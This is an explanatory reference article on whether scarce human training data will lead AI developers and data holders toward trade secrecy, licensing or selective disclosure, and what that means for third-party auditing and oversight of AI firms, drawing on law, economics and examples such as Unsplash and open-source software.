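# Will data scarcity push firms toward secrecy and weaken outside oversight of AI?

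## What data scarcity, trade secrets and outside oversight are

In artificial intelligence (AI), data scarcity means that demand for useful new human-generated training data is growing faster than the accessible supply. Human-generated data are the text, records, judgements and demonstrations that people, rather than models, produce. AI developers compete for such data, and a dataset is worth more to a developer when its rivals do not have it. One worry is that this competition will lead firms and researchers to keep more of what they know secret, leaving the outsiders who check AI systems for safety with less information.

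### Where human data enter a model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that predicts text. Developers build one in stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of writing. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. The human data at this stage come in bulk from sources such as web pages, books, computer code and academic papers. Most of the people who wrote this material did not have AI in mind.

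Post-training then turns the raw model into something useful. It needs less computing power than pre-training but far more human labour. People write demonstrations, which are sample requests with good answers, and the model trains on them directly. People also give preferences by judging the model's answers, and training rewards the kind of answer they favour. For mathematics and programming, developers use graded tasks, where software can check whether the model got the answer right. For these tasks, people mostly supply the problems and the means of checking the answers. Developers increasingly supplement these kinds of data with synthetic data, which a model or a simulation produces.

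Few developers publish what data goes into each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantities for one family of models. Pretraining used a mix of about 6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A second stage used 100 billion tokens that the team selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. A third stage, which trained the models to handle long documents, used 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the model's size and relied heavily on scientific papers. The team then used separate sets of demonstrations, preference pairs and graded tasks, and some of the demonstrations were synthetic. The second stage was less than a fiftieth the size of the first but focused on the skills the team most wanted, so a modest amount of the right data can matter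 a good deal to a developer that already has text from across the web.

An AI system can also use data without being trained on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up relevant documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the prompt. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) includes this among the uses of data in AI. A newspaper could in principle allow this kind of lookup but refuse to let anyone train on its archive.

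### Scarce data and unique data

IBM found that the biggest challenge for AI developers in 2024 was a shortage of high-quality data. Data overall is plentiful, though. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held over 300 billion pages in early 2026, according to the OECD's *Rethinking AI data*. Much of what developers now want is in private databases that web crawlers cannot reach. Constantin and colleagues give engineering files, patients' X-rays and customer support tickets as examples.

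Some of this material is also unique, meaning that only one or a few parties hold it and a rival cannot collect or reconstruct it cheaply. Data can be scarce without being unique. Chest X-rays may be hard to find on the open web, but thousands of hospitals keep them, so a developer turned away by one hospital can try another. A chemical company's records of twenty years of failed experiments, however, may have no substitute. The distinction matters because only holders of unique data can shut out a rival by refusing to share it.

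### Four ways to handle valuable knowledge

A firm that knows something valuable can patent it, publish it, license it under contract or keep it secret. The options differ in what other people learn and in what a court will stop them from doing.

A patent is a temporary legal right to exclude others from using an invention, including rivals who came up with it independently. In exchange, the firm must publish how the invention works. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out in its guide to trade secrets that this is risky, because many countries publish an application before deciding on it. If the application then fails, the applicant has revealed the secret without getting a patent.

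Publishing without a patent gives the knowledge to everyone. The author keeps copyright, which covers the particular text, images or code but not the facts and ideas in them. The European Union also grants a fifteen-year right to those who invest substantially in assembling a database. Its copyright law lets commercial AI developers mine copyrighted works for data unless the holder has expressly opted out, as Constantin and colleagues explain.

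Under a licence, the licensee gets whatever the contract allows, and the public usually learns nothing. A court will enforce the agreed purpose, period and fee against the licensee, but not normally against people who didn't sign the contract.

A firm that chooses secrecy shares its knowledge only with people who need it. The law then protects the firm against dishonest acquisition, such as when a departing employee breaches confidence or a competitor knowingly benefits from the breach. The firm has no exclusive right to the knowledge, so a rival may reach the same result through its own research. A rival may generally also buy the product and work out how it was made, though in some countries a sales contract can forbid this. The protection needs no registration and lasts as long as the knowledge stays secret.

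In practice, firms mix these options. They may patent a device but keep the manufacturing process secret, or license a secret to a partner who promises not to share it. Economists call it selective revealing when a firm publishes some knowledge but withholds the part that earns the profit. Disclosure is a broader term for making knowledge available to anyone outside the firm or research group, whether the public or a named party such as an auditor. Much of the argument about AI secrecy depends on which of these two kinds of disclosure people mean.

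### What the law counts as a trade secret

Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement, which binds every member of the World Trade Organization, sets three conditions, and the great majority of countries apply them:

- People in the relevant line of business do not generally know the information and cannot readily get it.
- The information has commercial value because it is secret.
- The holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, for instance with passwords, restricted access and confidentiality agreements.

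American law is similar. The U.S. Code (2021) expressly includes "compilations" among the kinds of information that can be trade secrets, which leaves room for datasets. *Trade Secret—Defined*, from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, extends the definition to facts that an employee has merely memorised on the job. Knowledge of failed approaches can also qualify, since it saves a competitor the expense of trying them.

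The duty to take reasonable steps gives firms a legal reason to be careful, because a firm that shares its information freely may lose trade secret protection. But information legally remains secret when its holder shows it to a limited number of partners under a confidentiality agreement. A developer can therefore, at least in law, let an auditor see a trade secret without losing it. WIPO does list audits among the risks to digital secrets, since each additional reader could leak them. It advises firms to limit what auditors may see and to require them to return or destroy the material afterwards.

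Patents protect the technical features of inventions, and in many countries data as such are not eligible. A firm might patent a new method of cleaning medical images, for example, but not the images themselves. The holder of a valuable dataset instead chooses between keeping it secret, licensing it and publishing it, with partial protection from copyright or the European database right. Evidence about how firms protect inventions therefore applies more readily to training methods than to training data.

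Trade-secret law is also an imperfect fit for data. WIPO's *Trade secrets and digital objects* says that raw data generally fall outside it, because the value usually lies in the analysis, but makes an exception for data that are unique or difficult to obtain. Somewhat inconsistently, it also recommends trade secrecy for both raw and processed data. The exception covers the sort of data that developers increasingly want.

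### Why information is hard to sell

A dataset or method is often hard to sell, even when it is worth more to someone else than to its owner. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which described what economists now call the disclosure paradox. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth without seeing it, but once he has seen it, he has it and no longer needs to pay.

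Arrow added that the paradox disappears if the seller can keep property rights in the use of the information, since the buyer can then look first and still owe money for using it. Where those rights are incomplete, buyers have to guess what the information is worth, perhaps from the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose archives of one kind are worth $1 million on average, and one owner knows hers is worth $3 million. A buyer who cannot inspect it offers about $1 million, so she keeps it, while owners of archives worth less than that are happy to sell.

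In the same paper, Arrow describes a separate problem with resale. Any buyer can reproduce information at little or no cost, so the first sale may destroy the seller's market. Both problems reduce what economists call appropriability, the share of an innovation's profit that the innovator can capture. Arrow did not think the law could fully fix this, because using information productively tends to reveal some of it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change firms.

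*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Developers train on text scraped from other people's websites, and competitors then train on the outputs of the developers' models, a practice known as distillation. In both cases, one party pays to produce information and another uses it for free.

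The paradox affects some kinds of knowledge more than others. A trick for training models more efficiently may fit into one sentence, and a buyer who hears it has the trick. The owner of a million medical images, by contrast, can show a buyer a thousand of them, which is enough to judge the quality but far too few to replace the collection. A buyer could also use a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs agreed code on private data without showing the data to either party, to measure how much a dataset improves a model before paying for it. Datasets should therefore be easier to sell than ideas, although a buyer might still resell them.

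### What outside oversight consists of

Outside oversight is scrutiny of an AI developer by people it does not employ, such as auditors, regulators, academics and journalists. Some of it needs no cooperation from the company. In 2016, reporters revealed that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by an "ethnic affinity" its algorithms had assigned to them (Katyal, 2019, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Three months later, the company removed the categories for housing, credit and employment advertisements. Other oversight depends on insiders who disclose information. Christopher Wylie risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements when he revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles.

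A third-party audit is a more formal, structured assessment of a model or developer by an independent organisation. It can involve evaluation, which measures what a system does, and verification, which checks whether a particular claim by the company is true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products. Developers that grant more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Government bodies have had some of this deeper access, and testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that developers fixed before release. In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators go further and work inside the developer with access to internal material.

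Overseers would like to see training data, among other things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples allows overseers to study how harmful behaviour emerges. Hidden data can also make test results unreliable. If a test's questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Ettinger and colleagues warn that outside researchers run into this problem when they work with models whose training data are undisclosed. The same problem affects alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not.

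### Two links and three positions

The worry about data scarcity combines two claims. The first is that as human data become harder to get, firms and researchers will hide more of their data and know-how. The second is that this secrecy will weaken oversight, because auditors and alignment researchers will find out less. Either claim can be true without the other. Developers might become more secretive for reasons unrelated to scarcity, such as fear of copyright lawsuits, and that would still weaken oversight. Or scarcity might lead them to guard their data closely against competitors while still showing them to auditors under a confidentiality agreement.

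Three positions on the question have taken shape:

- **Secrecy will spread.** Vincent and colleagues expect AI to make public information so easy to exploit that its producers will rely more on secrecy or invest less in producing it, unless they learn to bargain collectively.
- **Scarcity will lead to licensing.** On this view, which draws on the case that Constantin and colleagues make for data sharing that benefits both sides, developers that can no longer take what they need will pay for it, and owners will find that selling access earns more than hoarding.
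- **Secrets can be kept from rivals and still shown to overseers.** Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential and want independent auditors to examine them under secure conditions and publish their conclusions.

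## The case that demand for unique data will make knowledge more secret

The argument is that AI makes published information easier for others to exploit, so its producers gain less by publishing, while developers pay more for information that nobody has published. Producers would therefore withhold more, which would leave less fresh public data and raise the price of whatever is still private. Most of the support for this argument is theoretical, with a few measurements from photography and software.

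### AI weakens the old rewards for publishing

Information is easy to copy, so anyone who wants to earn a return on it has to limit its spread. Vincent and colleagues describe two groups of factors that keep information worth producing. The first is informational frictions, meaning intellectual property rights and the difficulty of extracting insights from complicated material. The second is what they call non-market factors, which are secrecy, government funding and market power.

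People who publish their findings keep some advantage over their readers because the insights are hard to extract. Suppose a pharmacologist publishes a long paper on why a family of compounds failed. In principle everyone has the result, but only a few specialists can do much with it, and the pharmacologist has a head start on them. A model that can read every paper in the field removes much of that head start. Copyright is little help because it doesn't protect facts and ideas, which AI is good at extracting.

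Vincent and colleagues therefore predict that producers will turn to secrecy or invest less. Firms that dominate an industry would have more reason to fund research that only they can exploit and to hide the results. The public would then lose the accidental benefits it now gets from private research.

Volunteers who never wanted to be paid may also stop contributing if they see that their work mostly strengthens large companies. Vincent and colleagues think that how much someone gains from public information depends on how well they can exploit it, which probably depends on capital.

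In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. About ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, writes that the agents built their strategy from a human research programme. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing solutions of this kind by hand for simpler equations. Other mathematicians could also build on that work, but few could use ten thousand agents to do so.

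Vincent and colleagues predict more secrecy but present no measurements, and some of the history they cite is evidence against their prediction. When printing and broadcasting made copying cheaper, governments repeatedly strengthened intellectual property rights, and during the Cold War the United States paid for basic research directly. Producers fall back on secrecy if the law and public funding fail to adjust.

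### Enclosure of the scientific commons

*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) compares AI to the enclosure of English farmland. Villagers once had rights to graze animals and gather firewood on common land. Between about 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners turned most of that land into private property, and the villagers lost those rights.

Williams regards the scientific literature as a commons too, since no one owns it and everyone shares it. It has survived because nobody could turn all of it into private wealth at once. Now an AI company can, by training a model on the literature and selling access to the model. Williams contrasts the trillions of dollars that AI companies hope to earn with the low billions that have gone back to the people who wrote the material, mostly through a settlement of about $1.5 billion over books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

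AI also puts pressure on the people who maintain the commons. Science depends on reviewers and editors to separate good contributions from bad, and AI has made bad ones very easy to produce. Williams cites a count of more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles in 2025 and argues that the volume is wearing down the volunteers who sort them.

The argument that enclosure will lead to secrecy needs a further assumption, that scientists who see others taking the gains will stop contributing. Enclosure alone doesn't make knowledge secret because, as Williams acknowledges, AI companies leave the existing literature in place, and a paper is just as readable after a model has trained on it.

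Gamburd suggests that mathematicians may come to guard their work to keep it from being taken, as they have before. In the sixteenth century Niccolò Tartaglia revealed his solution of the cubic equation to Gerolamo Cardano only under an oath of secrecy, and Isaac Newton later sent his method of calculus to Gottfried Leibniz as an anagram. Journals ended this practice by giving credit to whoever published first. They still do, though, so a mathematician who withholds a theorem today risks losing the credit to a rival or a machine.

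### Ideas that users give to models

Knowledge also reaches developers through their own products. An engineer who asks a chatbot to improve an unfinished design has to describe the design. Cao (2025), in *Black Box Absorption*, traces what may happen next:

1. The terms of service commonly give the provider a broad licence to use the text to improve its services.
2. The system logs the conversation, and automated filters may select it for human review. Novel and complex prompts are attractive candidates, because they make useful training material.
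3. Reviewers rate or rewrite the model's answers, and the provider adds the results to a dataset.
4. A later model trains on that dataset and may learn the logic of the design, which copyright does not protect.

If a competitor then gets a similar suggestion from the chatbot, the engineer has no practical way to find out where it came from. Cao argues that people may become less willing to put their best ideas into words. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often absorption happens. It also describes an opposing pressure, since people who refuse to use the tools may fall behind those who accept the risk.

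A January 2026 court ruling gave firms a more concrete reason for caution. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) reports that OpenAI defeated a trade-secret claim because the plaintiff had entered her secret into ChatGPT. The judge reasoned that this disclosed it to others who had no obligation to protect it. Many companies have banned public chatbots and moved to enterprise versions, and Cao notes that contracts for organisations often offer stronger guarantees. Firms can therefore use AI heavily while keeping their ideas out of the next model's training data.

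### A model of the choice

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. A firm has a piece of knowledge and must either publish it or keep it secret. Its choice depends on four quantities:

- *r* is what the firm earns by disclosing, for example scientific credit or patent income.
- *m* is the profit that exclusivity protects, which the firm makes because its rivals lack the knowledge.
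- *s* is the premium that AI developers pay for unpublished data.
- *q* is the chance that the secret leaks, or that a rival reverse-engineers or rediscovers it.

If the secret gets out, the firm loses both *m* and *s*. Secrecy is therefore worth (1 − *q*)(*m* + *s*) on average, and the firm discloses when

*r* > (1 − *q*)(*m* + *s*).

Let *r* = 4, *m* = 3 and *q* = 0.2, with money in millions of dollars. If developers pay no premium, *s* = 0 and secrecy is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Disclosure earns 4, so the firm publishes. If data become scarce and developers offer a premium of 5, secrecy is worth 0.8 × (3 + 5) = 6.4, so the firm chooses secrecy. It switches when the premium exceeds 2.

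The firm's ordinary business is the same in both cases, but publishing now also means losing the premium, which nobody will pay once any developer can train on the knowledge for free. Demand for data could make people secretive about knowledge in general in the same way, because a proof, a laboratory notebook or a list of failed experiments is also potential training data, and it is only unique until someone posts it online.

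AI may also reduce *r*. If *r* fell from 4 to 2, the firm would choose secrecy even without a premium. Patent law is one reason to expect such a fall. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* explains that an invention is patentable in the United States only if a human contributed significantly to it, so a firm that lets AI do the inventing has to choose between secrecy and giving the result away. Patents also look unattractive for much of AI itself. The law blog post *common questions on ai and trade secrecy* (Written Description, 2025) favours secrecy for training data, code and model weights, mainly because they are easy to keep secret. A patent application may become public in as little as 18 months, and a court may later find the invention ineligible.

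A higher chance of losing the secret, *q*, makes secrecy less attractive. If the premium stays at 5 but *q* rises to 0.6, secrecy is worth only 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. The firm goes back to publishing, and developers would have to offer a premium above 7 for it to choose secrecy.

AI could well raise *q*. It makes it easier to work out how a product functions or to piece together a secret from public information, and the law generally allows both. It may also narrow legal protection. Sprankling expects courts to start judging whether competitors could readily get the information by what AI can do rather than what people can do. In one case he cites, a court protected a fireworks company's customer list because it had taken hundreds of hours of cold-calling to compile. A rival with a good model might now compile a similar list quickly. It is less clear whether a firm may lawfully use AI to uncover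 a secret that someone else holds.

AI developers also have trouble keeping their own secrets. In three of the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers doubted that laboratories could maintain an advantage by keeping it internal. They cited staff changing jobs, espionage and rivals making the same discovery in parallel.

So scarcity favours secrecy, while AI that quickly rediscovers or reverse-engineers things works against it. Which effect wins probably depends on the kind of knowledge. A capable AI may reinvent an algorithm from first principles, but it can't deduce a hospital's patient records or the results of experiments that only one company ran. For unique data, *q* is therefore mostly the risk of a leak. The premium also applies mainly to data, and a training method earns little of it unless describing the method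 would help a rival recreate the data. The model therefore gives a much stronger reason to expect secrecy about unique datasets than about techniques.

It also leaves out intermediate options. A firm may be able to publish its findings and sell the underlying records privately, and so collect some of *r* and most of *s*.

### The feedback loop

In the most worrying version of the argument, secrecy leads to more secrecy. When one data holder stops publishing, the public supply of fresh data shrinks. Developers then bid more for private data, and the higher price tempts other holders to stop publishing too.

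In the same model, whether this happens depends on how much the premium rises when a firm stops publishing. Three firms with *m* = 3 and *q* = 0.2 that earn 4, 5 and 6 from disclosure would switch to secrecy when the premium passes 2, 3.25 and 4.5 respectively. At a starting premium of 2.5, only the first firm stops publishing. If its secrecy makes data scarce enough to raise the premium to 3.5, the second firm also stops, and if that raises the premium to 5, so does the third. But if the first firm's secrecy raises the premium only to 3, the other two keep publishing and the loop stops.

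There is some evidence that people share less of their work when it is used to train AI. In 2020 the photography platform Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 images for training commercial AI. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with similar ones whose work was not. The Spanish business school Esade summarizes the results in *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. The affected photographers uploaded about 40% fewer new images on average and were more likely to leave the platform. The effect grew after August 2022, when image generators became widely available, and professionals reacted more strongly than casual users. Over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images on the platform by an estimated 4%.

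This supports the first half of the loop, in which creators supply less public data once AI uses their work, but it is weaker evidence of secrecy. Affected photographers were three times more likely to join Unsplash's paid service, which bars AI training but still offers the pictures to customers. The researchers did not ask them why, and some may have objected to AI for reasons unrelated to money.

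Software offers a parallel. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models programmers who write a package, see how good it is and then decide whether to release it for free. Releasing it takes work, and the reward is attention from users, which can lead to jobs, consulting or sales of paid extras. When an AI agent chooses the package, the user may never learn its name. Tailwind CSS, a tool for designing web pages, is more widely used than ever, but its creator reports that visits to its documentation have fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%.

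AI also makes software easier to write, which encourages people to release more of it. In the model of Koren and colleagues, the loss of attention outweighs this effect if ordinary users rely on AI agents and maintainers earn their living from direct contact with users. Fewer packages appear and their average quality falls, and the decline reinforces itself because programmers build software out of other software. If only professional developers use AI, sharing increases instead. In the first case, the decline in sharing is a fall in *r* as defined above. It doesn't depend on a premium for private data, so open sharing could shrink even if data never became scarce.

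Knowledge can also become private without anyone deciding to hide it. A programmer who once asked for help on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, may now ask a coding agent. The solution ends up on the AI company's servers, where only that company can train on it. Vincent and Pham (2026), in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, call this a "quasi-enclosure". They concede that models keep improving and that the public still benefits because AI companies sell access cheaply, but they worry that the companies could raise prices or cut off access at any time. Their concession that models keep improving softens the 2025 argument of Vincent and colleagues, since a shrinking public commons has not so far left AI developers short of what they need.

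*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, a theoretical paper, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It assumes that people contribute because they want a public good to exist, but hope others will do most of the work. Once AI can supply contributions like theirs, they have more incentive to make contributions that take more effort, and overall quality rises. The paper differs from Koren and colleagues largely in the motives it considers. A volunteer who wants a good encyclopedia may move on to the harder articles, but taking on harder work doesn't earn a living for a maintainer who needs paying customers.

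Several things could break the loop:

- **Substitutes for human data.** If synthetic data work well enough, developers will stop bidding up the premium.
- **Faster rediscovery.** Holders gain little by waiting if a rival will soon find the same thing.
- **Better rewards for openness.** Vincent and colleagues expect a greater need for government funding of open research, and Koren and colleagues want new ways to pay maintainers.
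- **Rules about where data go.** Vincent and Pham suggest requiring AI companies to let users export their data, along with public infrastructure for running models.

The loop could also stop once no one else can be persuaded to keep knowledge secret. Academics whose careers depend on publication, for example, may benefit so much from disclosure that they would refuse any plausible premium for secrecy.

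### From secrecy to weaker oversight

The claim that this secrecy would also weaken oversight is a separate premise and needs its own support.

Proponents point out that outsiders, including safety researchers, learn much from documents that firms publish for other reasons, such as patents. In the Big Innovation Centre's *When AI Innovation Moves Beyond Intellectual Property*, Andersen argues that AI firms are abandoning the patent system for secrecy. Closed development gives outsiders fewer chances to examine and independently verify a company's work, so safety comes to depend on how well the company governs itself.

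Firms can also cite trade secrecy to refuse requests for information. They usually argue, according to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), that disclosure would let competitors free-ride on their investment and so discourage innovation. American agencies may also withhold trade secrets from people who file freedom of information requests, and secrecy claims come up when public bodies buy decision-making software from private companies.

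Trade secret claims are hard to check. Katyal notes that nobody can tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining the code, but disclosing the code could destroy the secret. Most companies just assert that it qualifies. If scarcity makes data more valuable, companies will probably make more of these assertions, including some that inspection would disprove.

Yet officials in other industries regularly see confidential information. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives the examples of inspectors entering drug factories, tax authorities demanding financial records and antitrust officials subpoenaing commercial details. These officials have access because lawmakers first decided what firms must do and what the government may therefore know. Where lawmakers have not decided this for AI, the developer chooses what to show. Even a right of access has limits, since banks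 have learned to game the stress tests that regulators use to check their finances.

In the disclosure model, scarcity makes firms slightly more reluctant to admit auditors. Showing a secret to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement leaves *m* and *s* unchanged but slightly raises the chance of a leak. Suppose an audit raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.25. With no premium for private data, this costs the firm 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. With a premium of 5, it costs 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. That is still small compared with the 6.4 that the secret is worth, and a legal requirement or an important customer's demand could easily outweigh it.

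Secrecy can help oversight if independent parties hold the secret information. Vincent and colleagues argue that testing a powerful AI system requires information the system has never seen. A hospital with unpublished scans, for instance, can check whether a diagnostic model works on new patients. They fear that the firms holding such information will merge until no independent party has any left to test the models with.

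## The case that scarcity will lead to licensing and sharing

Scarcity also raises the price that a holder can charge for access to its data. This can make it worthwhile to clean up disorganised records in private databases and offer them to developers. Many of these records were never public, and even a confidential sale lets one more party use them.

### Selling the same data many times

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with rice or an hour of an accountant's time. Data are non-rival because a thousand firms can train on the same million labelled images at once without using them up. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, conclude that society may gain a great deal when many firms use the same data, even allowing for people's privacy. Their earlier working paper, Jones and Tonetti (2019), gives the example of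 software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. Each hospital could train it on images of its own patients, but doctors everywhere would get better software if developers could use every hospital's images.

Non-rivalry also helps the seller, who can sell the same dataset repeatedly. How widely the owner sells it depends on how much value the data lose when rivals have them too. In a hypothetical example, an archive is worth $10 million to a developer that has it alone. If it is still worth $3 million to each of five developers when they all have it, five licences can bring in $15 million, so the owner sells widely. If it is worth only $1 million to each, five licences bring in $5 million, and the owner does better to sell to one developer for $10 million. Demand for unique data therefore favours exclusive deals, because sharing destroys most of the value for developers that want data mainly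 because their rivals lack them.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. The definition matters here because copying an archive doesn't damage it but may destroy the advantage that the first buyer paid for.

### Why firms may hoard data anyway

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms use labour and data to make competing versions of a product, such as self-driving cars. Every sale generates new data, because the cars record how people drive. Each firm can use its own data, sell some of them to an intermediary that bundles them with other firms' data, and buy the bundle. Selling brings in money, and the firm can still use everything it sold. But selling also lets competitors learn about the business and makes a newcomer more likely to take over the firm's market.

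The model sets the yearly rate of displacement at *δ*₀*x*²/2, where *x* is the share of its data that a firm sells and *δ*₀ is the strength of the threat. Because *x* is squared, the first data sold add little risk, and each further sale adds more than the last. The firm sells until the extra risk costs as much as the extra sale earns.

In Jones and Tonetti's numerical example, a firm that sold all its data would face a displacement rate of 20% a year, so it would last five years on average. Firms therefore sell only 13% of their data. A planner who weighed everyone's interests, including privacy, would share 56%. Jones and Tonetti chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to the real economy.

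The result changes when consumers own the data about themselves. They can sell it to every interested firm, and they don't mind which firm loses its market. Only privacy concerns limit their sales, and they sell 49% of their data. Welfare is then more than 99% of the best achievable, compared with about 93% when firms own the data. Banning data sales lowers it to about 40%, mostly because each firm can learn only from its own customers.

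Consumer ownership produces the good result assuming that consumers cannot promise to sell their data to only one firm. If they could, a firm would pay them for exclusive access and hoard the data again. Changing who owns the data may therefore achieve little unless something also prevents exclusive contracts.

The same formulas give some idea of whether scarcity would lead firms to sell more data. Doubling the importance of data in production, to the highest value that Jones and Tonetti consider, raises the share that firms sell from 13% to about 25%, so they still hold most of their data back. The share the planner would choose rises from 56% to about 83%. Firms also sell more when selling is less likely to get them displaced. If selling everything led to a displacement rate of only 1% a year, they would sell about 57% even at the original importance of data.

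Scarcity should therefore draw data mainly from holders that don't compete with AI developers. A hospital that licenses its scans risks little, because the developer is unlikely to compete with it, but a question-and-answer website may be helping to build a product that replaces it. A developer that sold its users' conversations to another developer would take the same risk that leads firms in the model to hoard data. Rivals do sometimes share data, though. Jones and Tonetti mention credit bureaus, which have long let many lenders use the same records about borrowers.

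### Publishing methods and keeping the data

Scarce data might even make firms more open about their methods. A firm usually needs other assets to profit from an invention, such as factories or a sales force. Economists call these complementary assets, and in much of AI the complementary asset is data. A better way of recognising objects in photographs is worth more to a company with a billion labelled photographs than to a company with none, so the first company can publish the method and still earn much of the profit from it.

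Hartmann and Henkel (2020), in *The rise of corporate science in AI*, used this idea to explain why companies were publishing a great deal of AI research when corporate publishing in general had been declining since the 1980s. According to Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm’s creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, Hartmann and Henkel argued that these companies published because their data let them benefit most from progress in the field. Hartmann, in *Profiting from Artificial Intelligence*, presents data as only part of the explanation.

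For example, Geoffrey Hinton's team at Google used the company's private speech and image data to show that distillation worked for large neural networks, then published the method without the data. But competitors can now use distillation on a developer's own model, so a published method can later weaken the data advantage that made it safe to publish.

This kind of publishing is called selective revealing. A firm that wants outside help could look for partners and negotiate with each, but that is slow and expensive, and the firm may not know who has the right skills. If it publishes part of its work, interested people can find it and improve it without a contract, often to earn the esteem of their peers. Jee and Sohn give the example of IBM, which publishes a lot of AI research and holds many AI patents but does not reveal the key knowledge behind its Watson platform. The practice is much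 older than AI, and ironmakers in nineteenth-century England openly shared production designs they might have patented.

Jee and Sohn also examined whether publishing firms benefit from what others do with their work. They tracked the later papers that cited AI papers companies had published between 2006 and 2017. As the citing papers became more numerous and more similar to the original, the company produced related patents at a higher rate. Outsiders did too, but the link was significantly stronger for the company. The company had no such advantage when other firms took up the work, since a larger share of industry papers among the citations was associated with more patents for both groups, to a similar degree. These are correlations, and a promising topic could attract both citations and patents without one causing the other.

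Rivals also affect how much research a firm does. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, which covers 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015, found that firms produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it.

Firms have reasons to publish besides exclusive data, such as recruiting researchers, keeping up links with universities and stopping others from patenting an idea. IESE, a Spanish business school, describes publishing as a way to inform investors about companies whose earnings are a poor guide to their prospects, such as biotechnology firms with no product on the market. A firm could lose any of these motives and publish less, even if its data remained as exclusive as before.

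The data argument therefore supports openness only where a company has data that its rivals cannot get. If several developers have trained on much the same web text and licensed data, one developer's main advantage may be a better training method, which it will want to hide. Wide licensing could thus make firms more secretive about methods while spreading the data. Developers have an especially strong reason to hide methods for producing good synthetic data or learning more from less data, since these would help rivals manage without the scarce data.

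### Letting software inspect a secret

Under Arrow's disclosure paradox, a buyer who has inspected an idea no longer needs to pay for it. Patents and confidentiality agreements help only after someone has misused the idea, and the seller then has to notice the misuse, prove it and win in court. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites research on 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many relationships never formed, possibly because founders feared imitation.

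Stephenson and colleagues propose to prevent misuse during the negotiation by having two software agents bargain inside a secure enclave. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The seller has an idea and knows what it is worth. The buyer does not.
2. Both sides choose whether to let their agents negotiate in the enclave. If either refuses, the seller reveals nothing and there is no deal.
3. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the idea.
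4. The seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent. They bargain, and the buyer's agent either makes an offer or walks away. The seller's agent checks that the offer matches the agreed way of splitting the gains.
5. If both agents accept, the enclave releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise it deletes the session.

Suppose an idea would earn the seller $400,000 without a deal but is worth $1 million with the buyer's investment. The deal creates an extra $600,000, which the agents in the model split equally. The buyer pays $700,000, so each side gains $300,000.

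A seller can also use cryptography to prove particular facts about a secret without revealing the rest, but the buyer has to know which facts to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who is shown proof that a purchase can lift 10,000 pounds on little petrol. The buyer expects a forklift but receives an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, confirmation that the United States had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. Inside the enclave, the buyer's agent can examine the whole idea, while the buyer learns only whether there is a deal.

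The paper is theoretical, and its main result assumes that the enclave is secure. Real enclaves have flaws, and attackers sometimes break into them. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to reconstruct it. Let *p* be the chance of catching each colluding provider and *C* the penalty that each pays if the collusion comes to light. The chance that nobody notices is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and collusion doesn't pay if the secret is worth no more than

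*k* × *C* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

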